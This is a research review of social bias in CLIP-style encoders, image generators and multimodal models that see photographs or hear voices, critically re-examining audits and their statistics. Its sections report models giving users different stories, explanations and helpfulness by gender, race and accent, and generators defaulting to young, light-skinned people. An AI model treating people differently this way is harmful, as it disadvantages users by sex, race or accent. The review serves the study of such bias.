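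The main measure, max skew, is the relative gap between two groups. If a model labels 12% of Black men and 8% of white men as criminal, the skew is 12/8 − 1 = 0.5. A skew of zero means parity, and there is no upper limit. For race, Al Sahili and colleagues averaged the skew over all pairs of groups. The table gives the mean of the three tests, calculated from their detailed results, with FairFace first and PATA second.

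| Model | Training pairs | Gender skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | 400 million, private | 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.87 / 1.31 |
| CLIP, larger | 400 million, private | 0.19 / 0.14 | 1.90 / 0.68 |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | 400 million, LAION | 0.32 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.33 |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 400 million, LAION | 1.12 / 1.14 | 1.10 / 0.87 |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | 2 billion, LAION | 0.50 / 0.71 | 0.52 / 0.61 |
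| OpenCLIP, larger | 2 billion, LAION | 1.21 / 0.57 | 1.53 / 1.66 |

In CLIP, the larger encoder had less gender skew on both image sets. In OpenCLIP, it had more race skew in all four comparisons and more gender skew in three. So a larger model isn't automatically fairer or less fair. The encoders also differ in input resolution and in how finely they divide an image, so size may not explain the whole effect.

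The evidence that more data increases bias is weaker than Al Sahili and colleagues suggest. They describe a uniform increase in bias when the dataset grows from 400 million to two billion image-text pairs, but average bias rises in only five of the eight comparisons and falls in the other three.

The paper's abstract and results section disagree about the effect of the data source. The abstract says LAION data reduce gender skew and increase race skew, but the results section describes OpenCLIP, which is trained on LAION data, as more gender-biased. The table supports the results section on gender. When the models are the same size and trained on 400 million pairs, OpenCLIP has more gender skew than CLIP in three of four comparisons, and less race skew in three of four. The gap in gender skew between the two larger models is big enough to make the data source a plausible cause. But each combination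 was trained only once, so part of any difference could be due to chance or to other training choices.

Skew also exaggerates gaps in rare labels. The larger CLIP model labelled 13% of FairFace portraits as criminal, with a gender skew of 0.23 on the crime test. The larger OpenCLIP model trained on 400 million pairs labelled 3% as criminal, but its skew was 2.18. If these skews applied to the "criminal" label alone, the rates for the two genders would be roughly 14.3% and 11.7% in CLIP, and 4.6% and 1.4% in OpenCLIP, a gap of about three percentage points in both models.

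The same problem affects the evaluation of three debiasing methods that leave the trained encoders unchanged. One of them, Bias Prompts, edits each caption's numerical representation to remove the directions that distinguish words such as "male" and "female". The table gives CLIP's results on the FairFace crime test before and after Bias Prompts is applied.

| CLIP encoder | Gender skew | Race skew | Portraits labelled criminal |
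|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 1.19 → 0.11 | 1.81 → 2.95 | 8% → 28% |
| Larger | 0.23 → 1.09 | 5.28 → 0.98 | 13% → 30% |

In the smaller model, Bias Prompts nearly eliminated gender skew but more than tripled the number of people who received the insulting label. SANER adjusts neutral captions so that they are equally close to their male and female versions. In the smaller OpenCLIP trained on two billion pairs, it reduced race skew on this test from 1.30 to 0.90 but raised gender skew from 1.07 to 1.89. Prompt Array, which adds learned tokens to the captions to make a person's group harder to infer from the similarity scores, reduced race skew in some OpenCLIP models but not in others.

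### The same test in ten languages

CLIP learned from English captions, and several developers have since adapted it to other languages. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested three such models in ten languages and concluded that each has more gender bias than its English-only baseline. The bias was worst, they found, in languages with few captions or with strong grammatical gender.

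The detailed results don't consistently support this. The text lists a gender skew of 2.58 for the model NLLB-CLIP on the English crime test, but in the full table 2.58 is its race skew. Its gender skew in the table is 0.07, lower than that of any English-only model in the comparison.

Another table gives the rates at which the models chose each kind of label, but its caption defines the abbreviations differently from *Data Matters Most*. If the earlier definitions apply, NLLB-CLIP labelled 12.8% of FairFace portraits as criminal in English and 40.5% in Xhosa, a South African language with few captions online. But its race skew on the crime test was only 0.49 in Xhosa, the second lowest of the ten languages, so an auditor who looked only at skew would consider Xhosa one of the fairest. Skew was highest in Finnish, at 17.27, although the model labelled just 1.1% of portraits as criminal in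 that language.

The high rate in Xhosa may reflect how poorly the model handles the language rather than a stereotype learned from Xhosa text. The researchers also used a language model to translate the captions and checked only a few of the translations. In the version published in December 2025, Al Sahili and colleagues added SigLIP-2, a model with built-in debiasing. It had less skew on communion and agency, but it amplified English crime associations in languages with few captions, such as Xhosa.

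### Does Stable Diffusion exaggerate its training data?

If training rewards a model for copying its data, amplification is puzzling. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, argue that much of it comes from comparing the wrong captions with the wrong prompts. They asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of 62 occupations, using four prompts and making 500 pictures for each combination. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, amplification is

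|G − 50| − |T − 50|

In one example, women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. However, the training captions often stated the person's gender, while the prompts never did. Women made up 40% of the engineers whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't. The model therefore showed no amplification relative to the training pictures whose captions, like the prompts, left gender out.

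The gap arises because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Removing captions that state gender therefore leaves a more stereotyped set of pictures, which more closely matches a prompt that omits gender.

Seshadri and colleagues narrowed the comparison in several ways. The last two rows reverse the method by using the training captions themselves as prompts.

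| Comparison for Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions as prompts, without gender words | 2.05 |

With both restrictions, about a third of the original figure remains. This remainder varies widely with the wording of the prompt, from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of", and for two of the four prompts it was not significantly different from zero. The averages in the last two rows were small but still significantly above zero, so some amplification may be real.

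Using captions as prompts changes the wording while the model stays the same, so it provides causal evidence that the choice of prompts produces much of the measured gap. It doesn't show how the training data shaped the model, because nobody retrained the model. The averages also exclude occupations that leaned towards one gender in the data and the other in the output. CLIP classified the people's gender.

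The adjustment explains the gap, but users still see it. Someone who types "engineer" gets 10% women from a model whose training pictures of engineers included 25% women. The unadjusted figure describes this result, while the adjusted one is better for judging whether training itself exaggerates stereotypes.

### What auditors can't learn from closed data

These calculations were possible only because LAION is public. OpenAI hasn't released the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP or fully described how it selected them. Outsiders therefore can't count the people in those images, check which words accompany them, or compare the model's bias with that of its data. Birhane and colleagues found the same lack of detail in Google's papers on the image generators Imagen and Parti.

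OpenAI's private data also affect open models through CLIP. LAION's creators used CLIP to select its image-text pairs, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder to interpret prompts. Seshadri and colleagues therefore couldn't determine how much of the remaining amplification came from the encoder. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) found that Stable Diffusion models with a CLIP text encoder learn biased first impressions of faces, such as who looks trustworthy. Hong and colleagues suspect that the CLIP filter favours data similar to CLIP's training set, but they can't test this without access to it.

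Public datasets can also become unavailable. LAION distributes links instead of pictures, and by September 2022 Girrbach and colleagues could retrieve only 90.7% of LAION-400M. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after a researcher identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it.

Even with full access to the data, researchers could not tell from the data alone which features cause a model's bias. To find out, they would have to train the same model several times, changing only one feature of the data, such as the share of women among pictures captioned "engineer", and measure how much the model's output changed.

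## Whom do image and video generators show when the prompt does not say?

Current image generators mostly show young, light-skinned adults when a prompt asks for a person without describing them. Gender varies much more between generators, and a small change in the prompt's wording can switch a model from drawing almost only men to drawing mostly women. Auditors measure this by sending a generator the same neutral prompt many times and counting who appears.

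The first large audits date from 2023. Bianchi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion exaggerated existing racial and gender disparities when prompts named only an occupation or a trait. They also found that asking for the opposite of the stereotype helped little. Luccioni and colleagues found persistent skews in Stable Diffusion even when prompts contained no demographic cues. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) reports that Fraser and colleagues found that DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion showed too few darker-skinned people in admired or high-status roles.

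Like the newer audits below, these studies used still images. A video generator also determines things such as who speaks and who acts. An audit of video therefore needs to record roles, screen time and voices as well as count faces.

### "A person" and "someone"

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable. Each model made 400 photorealistic images per prompt, for a total of 3,200 across both models, and software classified the faces.

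| Prompt | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Women, GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four prompts | 93.7% | 29.4% |

Pooling the two models gives 61.5% women, which looks fairly balanced although neither model is. GPT's average share of women falls from 29.4% to 15% when the prompt using the word "someone" is excluded, so an auditor's choice of words can halve the result.

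The software classed 95.9% of Gemini's faces and 96.9% of GPT's as white. It found no Black or Asian faces among Gemini's 1,600 images. If we treat the images as independent, the true rate for either group is probably below 0.2%.

On a six-step scale of skin colour from light to dark, 94% of GPT's images for "a person" fell into the two lightest categories, but 71% of Gemini's fell into the third or fourth. Two models with almost the same share of "white" faces can therefore differ visibly in skin tone. Makeup may explain part of the gap, because Gemini's images mostly showed women, often with blush on their cheeks, and blush makes the measured colour darker. Both models tended to generate young adults, with average estimated ages of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT.

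Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for male-dominated training data, but didn't test this. If so, the correction did not extend to race on these prompts, though it may have on others. In *T2I-BiasBench*, Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a magazine cover with "the most beautiful person in the world" and got a nearly even mix of four ethnic groups. They made only 15 images, but the contrast is a reason to test plain prompts as well as the glamorous or professional ones that developers are likely to have checked.

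Newer models still have strong defaults. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) requested three images for each of 1,831 neutral prompts and had a vision-language model score the results for stereotyping from 0 to 5.

| Generator | Images returned | Mean bias score | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 100% | 3.22 | 77.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 100% | 3.39 | 87.5% |
| GPT Image 2 | 99.7% | 3.49 | 99.6% |
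| Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image) | 78.8% | 3.16 | 98.2% |

GPT Image 2 followed prompts almost perfectly but had the highest bias score, so following prompts better doesn't make a model's unprompted choices less stereotyped. Nano Banana 2 had the lowest score, but it returned no image for about a fifth of the requests, mostly ones about race, religion and professions. If the missing images had scored as high as GPT Image 2's average, Nano Banana 2's score would rise to 3.23 and would no longer be lower than Stable Diffusion 3's. A single automated judge assigned the scores, and it may have stereotypes of its own.

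### People at work

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial generators on 75 prompts about people doing their jobs, with one image per prompt. An automated judge classified each image by whether it showed a man, and a human rater agreed with it on 135 of 140 images. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing software. The workforce figures below are averages of statistics that four language models looked up.

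| Type of job | Men in the pictures | Men in the US workforce | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.1% | +11.9 points |
| No strong stereotype | 68.3% | 49.8% | +18.5 points |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.0% | +5.5 points |

On average, the generators showed more men than the workforce contains in all three types of job. In female-dominated jobs, they showed 22.5% men, compared with 17.0% in the labour data. Contreras writes that the generators show fewer men in these jobs than the labour data do, and concludes that they amplify occupational stereotypes. The averages fit a general tilt towards men better than an exaggeration of stereotypes in both directions.

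Individual models behave differently, and their overall share of men gives little idea of how.

| Generator | Men, male jobs | Men, neutral jobs | Men, female jobs | Men, all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen-4 | 96% | 40% | 4% | 46.7% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 64% | 44% | 37.5% | 48.6% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 96% | 44% | 16% | 52.0% |
| Google Imagen 4 Fast | 88% | 60% | 24% | 57.3% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 96% | 88% | 16% | 66.7% |
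| Recraft V3 | 100% | 96% | 24% | 73.3% |

Gen-4 has the lowest overall share of men, but its share of men differs more between male and female jobs than that of any other model in the study. Its overall share is close to half because its errors in the two directions cancel out. Nova Canvas has almost the same overall share but a far smaller gap between the two types of job.

Even Nova Canvas may stereotype considerably. Contreras found no significant difference between its images of stereotypically male and female jobs, but each percentage rests on 25 images or fewer. The observed gap is 26.5 points, and the data are compatible with a true gap anywhere from about zero to more than 50 points. Refusals also complicate the results. Amazon's older Titan model refused nine prompts, mostly about authority figures and all from the 25 stereotypically male jobs, so its figure of 75% men in that category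 covers only the jobs it drew.

Contreras takes the differences in results between models as evidence that bias depends on developers' choices, and thinks rewritten prompts or filtered outputs most likely explain the better results. The differences do show that a commercial generator need not reproduce the imbalance of the workforce. But they aren't enough to determine which choice is responsible, because the models differ in training data, architecture and post-training all at once. The 13 models also don't represent 13 independent decisions. Imagen 4 and Imagen 4 Ultra have identical percentages in every category, as do two versions of FLUX1.1, which suggests that each pair shares whatever produces its defaults.

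A model that does well on gender can do badly on race. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared images from three fast, inexpensive generators with US census data. Each prompt named an occupation, a place or a surname. There were 50 prompts of each kind, and each generator made 100 images per prompt, for 45,000 in all. Surnames and places are useful because they correlate with race without stating it. The census provides the benchmark, so nobody has to decide what a fair share is. If 60% of Americans with a certain surname were Black and a generator showed Black people in 20% of its images for that surname, it would be off by 40 percentage points.

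Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people more than the other two models did, and drew lighter and more uniform skin. It also had the largest disparity for Black people on the surname and place prompts. The same product had come close to the labour statistics on gender in Contreras's test. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo departed furthest from the census overall but produced the widest range of skin tones. Whether matching the census matters more than showing a wide range of skin tones depends on what the pictures are for.

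### How attractive the people are

A prompt that specifies race and sex still leaves the rest of a person's appearance to the generator. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. The prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic and national labels with two sexes and eight occupations, and never mentioned looks. A group of 550 Americans rated the looks of a sample of the generated faces, along with photographs of real people, from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with enough rated images scored higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points.

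The extra attractiveness varied by group. In automated ratings, faces from prompts for white people scored highest on average across the 27 generators, and faces from prompts for Nigerians scored lowest. The rating software itself might score white faces higher, so Alvero and colleagues also applied it to photographs. The table shows the gap between white and Black faces in standard deviations.

| Automated measure | Photographs | Generated faces |
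|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| CelebA/SwinFace | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The gaps are wider for generated faces on all three measures. A constant bias in the software would produce equal gaps in both columns, so the generators probably add to the gaps, although the software could also respond differently to synthetic images.

The same software is unreliable for tracking changes between model versions. Midjourney's advantage over photographs shrank from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8 by the software's ratings, but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points by human ratings.

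Such faces can affect how people judge real job applicants. In an experiment with 570 Americans, participants who first saw applicants with attractive AI-generated faces rated other applicants, shown with ordinary photographs, as less hireable and less trustworthy. Seeing retouched photographs had no such effect. The researchers chose generated faces that had been rated highly attractive, so typical ones might have a smaller effect.

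### Which country the pictures come from

A prompt for "a wedding" or "a house" also leaves out the country. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) asked five open models for pictures of 36 subjects in China, India, Kenya, South Korea, Nigeria and the United States, and again without naming a country. The researchers converted the pictures to numbers with CLIP, sorted them into clusters of similar images, and compared how each country's pictures were distributed over the clusters. The closest match was between pictures with no stated country and American ones, which scored 0.892 on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. China and South Korea scored nearly as high, at 0.888, and Kenya and Nigeria scored 0.864.

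The top two scores are too close to rank with confidence. The method also reduced each picture to two numbers before clustering, which can discard cultural detail. CLIP was trained on English captions, which is another limitation. But sample pictures of couples, chefs and farmers look almost the same with and without "United States" in the prompt, which supports the finding.

In a smaller test of 12 occupations, the five models drew mostly men as athletes, chief executives and police officers, and mostly women as nurses, hairdressers and librarians. Only teachers were split almost evenly. For most jobs, the models drew mainly light-skinned people. But some prompts were not neutral. Those for fashion models mentioned makeup, jewellery and "a high-fashion outfit", any of which could suggest a woman.

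Naming the country doesn't guarantee variety either. Jaiswal and colleagues prompted four models with "people celebrating a festival in India". Of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures, 96% showed a recognisable Indian festival, but it was almost always Holi or Diwali, the two best known abroad. All 15 of Gemini's pictures showed one of those two, though with so small a sample, other festivals could still make up as much as 18% of its output for this prompt. They conclude that alignment training doesn't fix cultural narrowness, but one prompt isn't enough to establish that.

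In the gender results for "a doctor performing surgery", Stable Diffusion 1.5 had by far the lowest bias score, but surgical clothing hid the person's sex in 42% of its pictures. Jaiswal and colleagues recommend such clothing as a way to reduce bias, although it only makes bias harder to measure. Gemini drew a woman every time for the same prompt. The published "bias amplification" for that result is 0.00, but the paper's own formula, which adds up each group's distance from an equal share, gives 1.0 when one of two groups is absent. Because the formula doesn't compare output with training data, it also can't support the claim that two of the models go beyond the stereotypes they learned.

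### When one model works from another's output

People often refine a picture in several rounds. *Exposing Blindspots* tested repeated editing by asking models five times in a row to make a picture represent a given subject and country. Raters from each country judged image quality and cultural accuracy. For Nigeria, the combined rating fell by more than 60% in four of the five models, while an automatic measure of how well the picture matched the prompt barely changed.

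General damage from repeated editing could explain most of this decline, since the rating mixes quality with accuracy. Pictures of the United States deteriorated just as much, and pictures of Kenya much less, so cultural bias may not be the main cause. The experiment in which models changed a picture's country gives clearer evidence of uneven treatment. Models often left a person's skin colour and features unchanged when the target was an African or Asian country, and tended to turn such scenes into paintings while American scenes stayed photographic.

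In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) studied exchanges between two models. The vision-language model LLaVA described a photograph in up to 60 words, with instructions to focus on the person's activity or emotion, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated a new picture from the description. The photographs came from RAF-DB (faces) and PHASE (everyday scenes). Some percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

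| Photographs | Group | Before | After one exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy faces, RAF-DB | Women | 59% | 92% |
| Happy faces, RAF-DB | People aged 40 or over | 25% | 8% |
| Happy faces, RAF-DB | Asian people | 16% | 0.7% |
| Happy faces, RAF-DB | Black people | 8% | 20% |
| Happy people, PHASE | Women | 50% | 77% |
| Dance and music, PHASE | Women | 23% | 66% |
| Sports, PHASE | Women | 9% | 20% |

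The descriptions explain much of this. They nearly always used "person" or "they" and rarely mentioned age or ethnicity, so the generator filled in gender, age and ethnicity with its own defaults. For happy faces in RAF-DB, the original person's group barely predicted the generated person's group. Agreement beyond chance was 0.09 for gender, 0.02 for age and −0.02 for ethnicity, where 1 would be perfect.

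A simple model of the process shows when bias would build up over several rounds. Suppose that a share r of the descriptions reveals the person's sex, that the generator respects it, and that for all other descriptions it draws women in a share d of cases. If women make up a share x of the current pictures, their share in the next round is

new x = r·x + (1 − r)·d

If no description reveals sex, r is zero and the share jumps to d in the first round and stays there. If half of the descriptions reveal sex and d is 80%, the share of women in a collection that starts at 50% rises to 65%, then 72.5%, then about 76%, and never passes 80%. So repeated exchanges can gradually spread a generator's default, but they can't push the output beyond it unless the descriptions become more stereotyped along the way.

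The published results aren't enough to test this prediction. Dogan and colleagues used a single exchange in their large experiments because successive rounds produced such similar pictures and descriptions. Their data show a shift after one exchange, but not whether it builds up over many. The mix of people shown could still change slowly even if pictures look similar from one round to the next.

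Part of the measured shift could also come from the labels, because human annotators labelled the original photographs and LLaVA labelled the new pictures. Having LLaVA label both sets would remove that difference. Another test would be to repeat the exchange with descriptions that state the person's apparent sex, age and ethnicity, and see whether the shift disappears.

The shift didn't always match a stereotype. Women became more common in sports as well as in dance, which suggests that this generator generally tends to draw young women. A different generator could shift the same photographs the other way, since GPT and Gemini differ so much in whom they show for "a human being".

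The risk is greater if developers train new models on generated pictures, a feedback loop that *Who Defines Fairness?* also mentions. In an exchange between finished models, d stays fixed, but training on the output can change d, and each new generation of models would then start from a more skewed default.

### Generators built from experts

At least two of the generators in these audits use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design or derive from a model that does. HiDream-I1, one of the five models in *Exposing Blindspots*, is a diffusion model with MoE layers. Nano Banana 2 derives from Google's MoE model Gemini 3 Pro.

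Neither HiDream-I1 nor Nano Banana 2 stands out from the models it was compared with. In *Exposing Blindspots*, the similarity between American pictures and pictures with no stated country hardly varied among the five models, so HiDream-I1 had much the same American default as the others. It also drew doctors mostly as men and nurses mostly as women. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Nano Banana 2's bias score was within 0.4 points of the other three generators' scores, even without allowing for its refusals. These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of architecture, because the models also differ in size, training data and developer.

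None of the audits recorded which experts processed a picture or tried changing them, so they don't show whether routing affects who appears. Researchers could test this on HiDream-I1 or on Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, another MoE generator with downloadable weights. In a generator that starts from random noise, the same prompt and noise produce the same picture, so if researchers change only the router, any difference in the picture comes from that change.

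Suppose researchers generated 1,000 pictures of "an engineer", changed the routing, and generated them again from the same noise. If 60 pictures changed from men to women and 55 from women to men, the routing would affect individual pictures but barely change the overall balance. If 100 changed from men to women and 15 from women to men, it would shift the balance too. The researchers would compare these results with those from random routing changes that reduce image quality by the same amount. They should also alter early and late steps separately, because a diffusion model settles a picture's broad composition before its details, and a person's apparent sex may be fixed well before the last experts run.

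## Do models treat people differently when they see or hear them?

A typed request can leave out everything about the person who wrote it. A photograph shows a face, and a recording carries the speaker's pitch and accent, which are hard to hide. A model that uses these cues can give two people different answers to the same request. In controlled tests, this happens often on open-ended tasks, such as writing a story or recommending hobbies, and much less often on exam questions.

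### Photographs of the user

Many bias tests show a model a picture of a person and ask it to judge, for example, whether the person is a chief executive or a secretary. Models now often decline to answer, which leaves too few answers to compare groups reliably. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried 300 prompts from each of four such benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100% of them, GPT-5 refused 49% to 97%, and the open model InternVL3.5-38B refused 61% to 80%.

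These figures count "unsure" as a refusal, although in a test like BBQ it would be the correct response to a question that can't be answered from the picture. A high refusal rate can therefore be good behaviour, but it doesn't show how the model treats people in tasks it does carry out.

Hirota and colleagues instead use prompts in which the user writes "I've attached my photo" and then asks for something unrelated to it. None of the five models they checked refused. The portraits come from FairFace, and the sets used to compare men with women have the same mix of races and ages.

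They gave 20 models three tasks. In the first, each model wrote 500 stories per group about an imaginary person, and another language model extracted the character's job, education, family situation and other attributes. The models also explained 120 college-level terms, such as "eigenvalue", and a language model judged whose explanation was the most technical. Finally, they answered exam questions in six subjects, and the researchers compared accuracy between groups. All three tasks use total variation distance from equal shares, rescaled so that 100 is the maximum:

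score = 100 × ½ Σₐ |pₐ − 1/n| / (1 − 1/n)

Here n is the number of groups and pₐ is group a's share. If 80 of 100 stories about nurses went to female users, the score for "nurse" would be 100 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 60. The story score is the average over all attributes.

| Model | Stories, gender | Stories, race | Explanations, gender | Exam questions, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
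| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 17.7 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 21.2 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.6 | 23.7 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 37.6 | 24.5 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.0 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

For gender, a score of 14.5 is equivalent to a 57–43 split between male and female users, and a score of 48.0 to a 74–26 split. On exam questions, a score of 1 corresponds to accuracies of about 80% and 78.4%. Models' scores on different tasks are barely correlated (−0.11 to 0.21).

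Chance raises these scores, because a difference in either direction counts as bias. If an occupation appeared in 30 stories and every group were equally likely to get it, its score would still average about 14 for gender and 21 for race. Rare attributes count as much as common ones in the average, and Hirota and colleagues don't report what a fair model would score. The race scores for stories, which range from 16.8 to 27.8 across all 20 models, may therefore be largely noise. A gender score of 48 is much harder to explain by chance. The differences also follow familiar stereotypes. For example, GPT-4o is more likely to write about a mechanic for a male user and a nurse for a female one.

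Chance would produce a score of about 2 on explanations, and many models scored not much higher. According to the paper's appendix, male users received the harder explanation 90% of the time in computer science, but the scores in the paper's results table imply no more than 59% for any model.

The four commercial models had less bias in stories than the open ones on average (19.0 compared with 29.3, combining gender and race). The researchers suggest that continued monitoring after release may explain this, but they didn't test it. However, GPT-4o, a commercial model, had a higher gender score for stories than Gemma 3 27B, an open one. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-VL-7B not to judge people by race, gender or appearance, its gender score for stories fell only slightly, from 27.3 to 25.2.

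### Stereotyping or personalisation?

Hirota and colleagues argue that a model is stereotyping if it simplifies an explanation for a woman, because neither the photograph nor the request contains anything about her knowledge or interests, so the model must be guessing from her sex. They accept some adaptation to the user, such as giving a story's character the user's gender, and leave the character's gender and race out of the score. They also didn't test age, because it makes sense to simplify an explanation for a child.

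Their reply is convincing for explanations but weaker for stories. Suppose a model gives female users female characters, which the researchers allow, and tends to make female characters nurses. Male and female users will then get stories about different jobs, even if the model ignores the user when it chooses the job. That would still be a stereotype, but about women in fiction rather than the user. Fixing the character's gender in the prompt would separate stereotypes about characters from judgements about users.

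It is also unclear whether seeing a user produces more bias than reading about one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 27.3 for gender in stories when users attached photographs, while the text-only Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.4 when users stated their gender in writing. Hirota and colleagues suggest that multimodal training may amplify bias, but the two tests differ in both the model and the cue. Giving the vision-language model the written statements would show which difference matters.

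Pictures of other people in the prompt can also affect a model, since users sometimes include a few worked examples to show what they want. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) had models predict "his" or "her" for people photographed at work. Without examples, MiniCPM-o 2.6 had an error rate 27.5 points higher for women than for men. After eight examples that all showed women, its error rate was 27.2 points higher for men. Xiang and colleagues also report that three of six models reverse the direction of their bias between two captioning datasets, but in the smaller dataset each of these gaps comes from a single picture.

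A model can be accurate about a picture and still give a biased answer. In *Bias in the Picture* (Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza, 2025), GPT-4o rated 15 models' answers to questions about news photographs. Phi-4's answers were the most faithful to the images but had the second-highest bias score, though the scores came from a single automated judge.

### Voices

Older voice systems usually converted speech to text before a language model processed it, which removed the speaker's accent and pitch. Many newer models process the sound directly. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of these newer models on 1,370 real and synthetic recordings. Each recording of a man had a matching one of a woman of similar age and accent saying the same words. The models had to choose which of two terms better described the speaker,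 such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant".

The researchers measured bias with the log odds ratio, which is zero if the speaker's gender makes no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest value for professions, at 0.63. At that level, a model that chose the stereotypically male job for 50% of women would choose it for about 65% of men. Three of the eight models showed no significant bias.

Two of those three, Llama-Omni and Voxtral, were also poor at recognising a speaker's gender, with accuracies of 36% and 53.5%, compared with 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model can't treat male and female voices differently if it can't tell them apart, so a low bias score may reflect limited ability rather than fairness. Developers who improve a model's understanding of voices should therefore test it for bias again.

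To compare voice with text, Holtermann and colleagues gave the models the same words in writing, next to a typically male or female name. Gemini 2.5 Pro's log odds ratio for professions was 0.23 with text and 0.63 with voice. Averaged over the models, voice raised the ratio by 0.11 for professions and 0.14 for adjectives. This is stronger evidence than the Qwen comparison because the model stays the same, though a voice may simply be a clearer sign of gender than a name. Changing the pitch of the recordings also changed how strongly the models stereotyped, so the sound itself affects the answers.

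Few users ask a model to choose between two labels for them. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used open-ended tasks, much like those with photographs. For gender, 91 actors spoke the same 12 neutral sentences. For accent, 406 people with six different first languages read the same English paragraph. Scores again run from 0 to 100, and for gender they equal the percentage of one group's answers that would have to change to match the other group's. The researchers also shuffled the speakers between groups 10,000 times to measure how high a score chance alone would produce.

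| Task | Mean gender score | Models with significant gender bias | Mean accent score | Models with significant accent bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest hobbies | 14.0 | 12 of 12 | 12.3 | 6 of 12 |
| Write a story | 12.1 | 12 of 12 | 9.9 | 6 of 12 |
| Profile a luxury shopper | 10.6 | 12 of 12 | 11.7 | 3 of 12 |
| Cast an actor | 6.1 | 12 of 12 | 8.3 | 3 of 12 |
| Review a job candidate | 1.9 | 5 of 12 | 2.3 | 1 of 12 |

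The gender results are much firmer than the accent results, although the mean scores are similar. In the hobby task, gemma-3n-E2B's accent score of 16.4 was consistent with chance, while Step-Audio-2-mini's score of 5.6 was statistically significant. Scores reported without a significance test can therefore mislead, including those from photographs.

The highest score in either comparison was 45.9, for gender bias in the hobbies recommended by a model called DeSTA, which suggested cooking and yoga more often to women and hiking and martial arts more often to men. Lin and colleagues write that the groups' distributions barely overlap at this score, but by their formula the overlap is 54%. The low scores for job candidates are not very reassuring, because the recordings gave the models little to assess. They contain neutral sentences or a set paragraph instead of answers to interview questions.

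A speaker's voice can also affect how helpful the answer is. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) used voice cloning to produce the same words in six English accents, each in a male-sounding and a female-sounding voice. Across 2,880 interactions with three models, voices with Eastern European accents got less helpful answers, particularly when they sounded female. Human raters found larger differences between accents than language-model judges did, so an audit that uses only automated judges may underestimate the problem. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Klejch, 2026) also found that the relevance and length of answers varied with the combination of accent and gender.

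But accent doesn't always matter. In *VoiceBBQ* (2025), a spoken version of BBQ, Qwen2-Audio answered 13.3% of the ambiguous gender questions correctly when they were spoken in a US accent and 13.4% when they were spoken in a UK accent. Age has received less attention than gender or accent, but *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) found that all three consistently influenced models' decisions and recommendations.

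### Search results

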